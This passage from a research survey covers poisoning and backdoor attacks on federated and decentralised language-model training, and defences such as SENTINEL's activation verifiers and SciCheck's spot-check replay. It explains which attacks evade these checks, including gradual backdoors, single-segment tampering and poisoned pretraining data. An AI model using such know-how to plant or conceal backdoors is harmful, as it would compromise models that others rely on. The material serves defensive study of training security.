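On the Stack Overflow data, an untargeted attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious. Plain averaging was unaffected when fewer than 5% of clients (about 17,000 users) were malicious, though another passage in the paper gives the limit as 2%. Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured some damage with as few as 0.01% malicious clients on other datasets, so the limit evidently depends on the task.

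Plain averaging is still unsafe despite this result. A single client can control the average completely, so the attack in this test must have been weaker than it could have been. The server used Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter, which may have reduced the damage. The test also did not include backdoors.

If 0.01% of these users were malicious, those 34 users would fill only seven or eight of the 75,000 places. A backdoor that needs many rounds of small changes would be very hard to plant this way, but one scaled-up update could be enough. Lycklama and colleagues make a similar argument for limiting the length of updates, which stopped all the single-round attacks they tried. A length limit is the crudest check, but it may therefore be the most useful one for phones, and it is also the easiest to combine with secure aggregation.

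### Language models trained across untrusted machines

Volunteers and companies can also pool machines to train a language model that none of them could train alone. DiLoCo resembles Federated Averaging. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, trains it for many steps (often hundreds), and then sends the total change as one update.

Updates that combine many training steps are large, but they may also be easier to compare. Suppose each step moves the model by 1 in a direction that all the machines share and by 10 in a new random direction. After one step, an update has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the shared direction. After 500 steps, the shared part has length 500 and the random part has length $10\sqrt{500} \approx 224$, so the cosine similarity is 0.91. Differences caused by uneven data don't cancel as the random movements do, because they push a machine in the same direction at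 every step.

Each mistake also matters more. A run of 100,000 steps would have only 200 exchanges, so each poisoned update the server accepted would count as much as 500 steps of one machine's training.

If the model is too big for one machine, the participants can use pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into stages and gives each machine one stage. A machine receives activations from the previous stage, runs its own layers and passes the results on. Activation gradients, which describe how a small change in each activation would affect the error, then travel backwards through the stages. Usually several machines hold copies of the same stage and work on different text.

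No machine in a pipeline sends an update for the whole model. Rules such as Krum can still compare the parameter gradients of machines that share a stage, but a malicious machine can also corrupt the activations it passes to the next stage. The resulting errors can grow through later layers and make honest machines look malicious.

### SENTINEL

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average of the activations it has seen,

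$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the current average over all machines at that stage. It keeps a similar average for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Because these averages belong to the stage, machines can join and leave without making the history useless, which is an advantage over FLDetector.

When a machine sends its activations or gradients, the verifier measures how far they are from the running average in four ways:

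- the mean absolute difference between entries;
- the squared distance after rescaling both sets of numbers to the same mean and spread;
- the share of entries with opposite signs;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of numbers onto random directions and compares the resulting distributions.

All four are statistical measures, although the verifier often applies them to a neural network's hidden activations. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave learned distance measures for future work.

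The verifier sets its thresholds from recent honest measurements. It starts with a tolerance of 1.5 times their interquartile range on either side of the median. If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, that range is 0.2, so the verifier flags anything more than 0.3 from the median. This would flag about 4% of honest measurements on each measure if they were normally distributed, so the verifier adjusts the tolerance to keep false positives at a chosen rate, such as below 1%. It bans a machine after five violations, or immediately if one is extremely large, and removes a violation from the count after 100 clean steps.

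The main experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at any one time. All the machines were honest for the first 1,000 of the 5,000 steps, which gave the verifiers reliable averages to start from. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Malicious machines caught | Final error with SENTINEL | Final error without it |
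|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 91.7% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Across more than 75 attack setups, SENTINEL caught attacks that greatly raised the model's error more often than attacks that raised it only a little. Four attacks on gradients went completely undetected and left the error between 3.89 and 3.99. Their effect was small compared with an error of 11.76, but not negligible. If the error is the usual average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next word or word fragment, an increase of 0.17 makes that probability typically about 16% lower.

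The running average mattered a great deal. Without it, the verifiers compared machines only with the current average, 77% of the machines they flagged for sending old activations were honest, and the final error was 6.25. Results were less consistent for larger models. With 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed every machine that added noise to its activations, and 62.5% of the machines it flagged for sending old activations were honest.

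Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack in which malicious machines tracked their own running averages and gradually pushed the signals in a chosen direction. SENTINEL detected every malicious machine. However, the attack was far from subtle, since it raised the error to about 7.78 when there was no defence. A patient attacker would presumably make much smaller changes.

### A weak attack can still plant a backdoor

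Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do little harm. They prove that if corrupted signals stay within the detection threshold, training still approaches a solution, to within a distance proportional to that threshold. This supports their claim about attacks meant to disrupt training, which are the only attacks SENTINEL is designed to stop. But both the proof and the experiments concern the model's error on ordinary text, and a backdoor can leave that error almost unchanged. They describe backdoors as a separate, unsolved threat.

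Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that a backdoor attack is possible in a pipeline. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on financial conversations and gave an attacker control of one of the pipeline's four stages. The attacker never saw the model's input or output text, but knew the original model and which layers it controlled.

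The backdoor barely changed the validation error, but when a harmful request contained the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases. It survived because the attacker had introduced it gradually. The same safety training erased a version inserted all at once.

This would count as a very weak attack by SENTINEL's measure. Ersoy and colleagues did not test it against SENTINEL, and their attacker controls an entire stage, which breaks SENTINEL's assumption that most machines at each stage are honest. With an honest majority, the other machines would dilute the change and provide a better reference. But a running average is designed to adapt to slow changes, so there's little reason to assume it would expose a backdoor introduced slowly.

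### Repeating the client's work

A server could check whether the client did the work it was assigned, rather than what its update looks like. Having a second, honest machine repeat every calculation would catch any tampering, but it would use half the available computing power. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' comparison, throughput was 6,483 tokens per second with duplication and 12,966 with SENTINEL.

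Spot checks are cheaper. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a way for one scientist to verify a model that another has trained. Two honest runs that start from different random parameters end with different models, so comparing finished models proves nothing. Short stretches of training, however, are almost exactly repeatable. The procedure is:

1. The two scientists agree on the data, the model and the training method.
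2. During training, the first scientist saves the model's parameters at the start and end of each 50-step segment and publishes a fingerprint of these files, so that nobody can alter them later.
3. The verifier picks several segments at random.
4. The verifier repeats each one from its saved starting point and rejects the run if any result is too far from the saved endpoint.

If a share $s$ of the segments is fake and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the run passes with probability at most about $(1 - s)^k$. With ten checks, this bound is 35% when a tenth of the run is fake and 0.1% when half is. The measured pass rates were 31% to 49% in the first case and 0% in the second. The verifier needs 29 checks to have at least a 95% chance of catching a run that is one-tenth fake.

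SciCheck also examines statistics of the gradients, partly with a neural network trained on the verifier's own run. One statistic is the ratio of the square of the average gradient entry to the average squared entry. Reversing a random share $s$ of the signs multiplies the average by $1 - 2s$ but does not change the squared entries, so the statistic is multiplied by $(1 - 2s)^2$. Reversing 30% of the signs cuts it to 16% of its normal value, which is easy to notice, while reversing 10% leaves it at 64%.

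Repeating the work was much more effective than either kind of inspection. The neural network rejected almost no runs at its original settings. No detector that used only the gradient statistics could tell fabricated runs from honest ones, because the fabricated statistics were copies of real ones with a little noise added. Spot checks alone gave the same results as the full system for two of the three types of model and slightly better results for the third.

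These checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the models had at most 500,000 parameters. Verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trained a complete reference model. That model helps set the tolerance, which must allow for small differences between repeated calculations on graphics processors. For one type of model, the tolerance was as high as 0.84, so a segment could pass even if its endpoint was off by 84% of the distance the model should have moved.

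Spot checks are best at catching attackers who cheat throughout training. An attacker who plants a backdoor by tampering with a single segment is caught only if the verifier happens to check that segment, and the chance of that was 1.5% to 12% in Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues' experiments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor attack needed only one round of training.

The verifier also needs the training data. That requirement is realistic when a coordinator assigns public text to the machines that train a language model, but a federated server does not have its clients' data. In principle, a client could give a zero-knowledge proof that it had trained correctly on its hidden data. The time needed to produce the proof would be a serious obstacle, since RoFL already takes a long time to prove a simple limit on an update's length.

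SciCheck caught every run with poisoned labels because the verifier repeated the training on the correct, agreed data. If the agreed data is poisoned, an honest verifier reproduces the poisoned result. A zero-knowledge proof of correct training would have the same weakness, since a client can train correctly on mislabelled pictures, as in the simplest version of *Attack of the Tails*.

The same problem can begin before any clients are involved. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes training language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text that included poisoned examples. The backdoors survived several later stages of training on clean data, which turned the models into agents that use a computer's command line. A verifier who repeated every step of that training on the same text would find no discrepancy and end up with the same backdoor.
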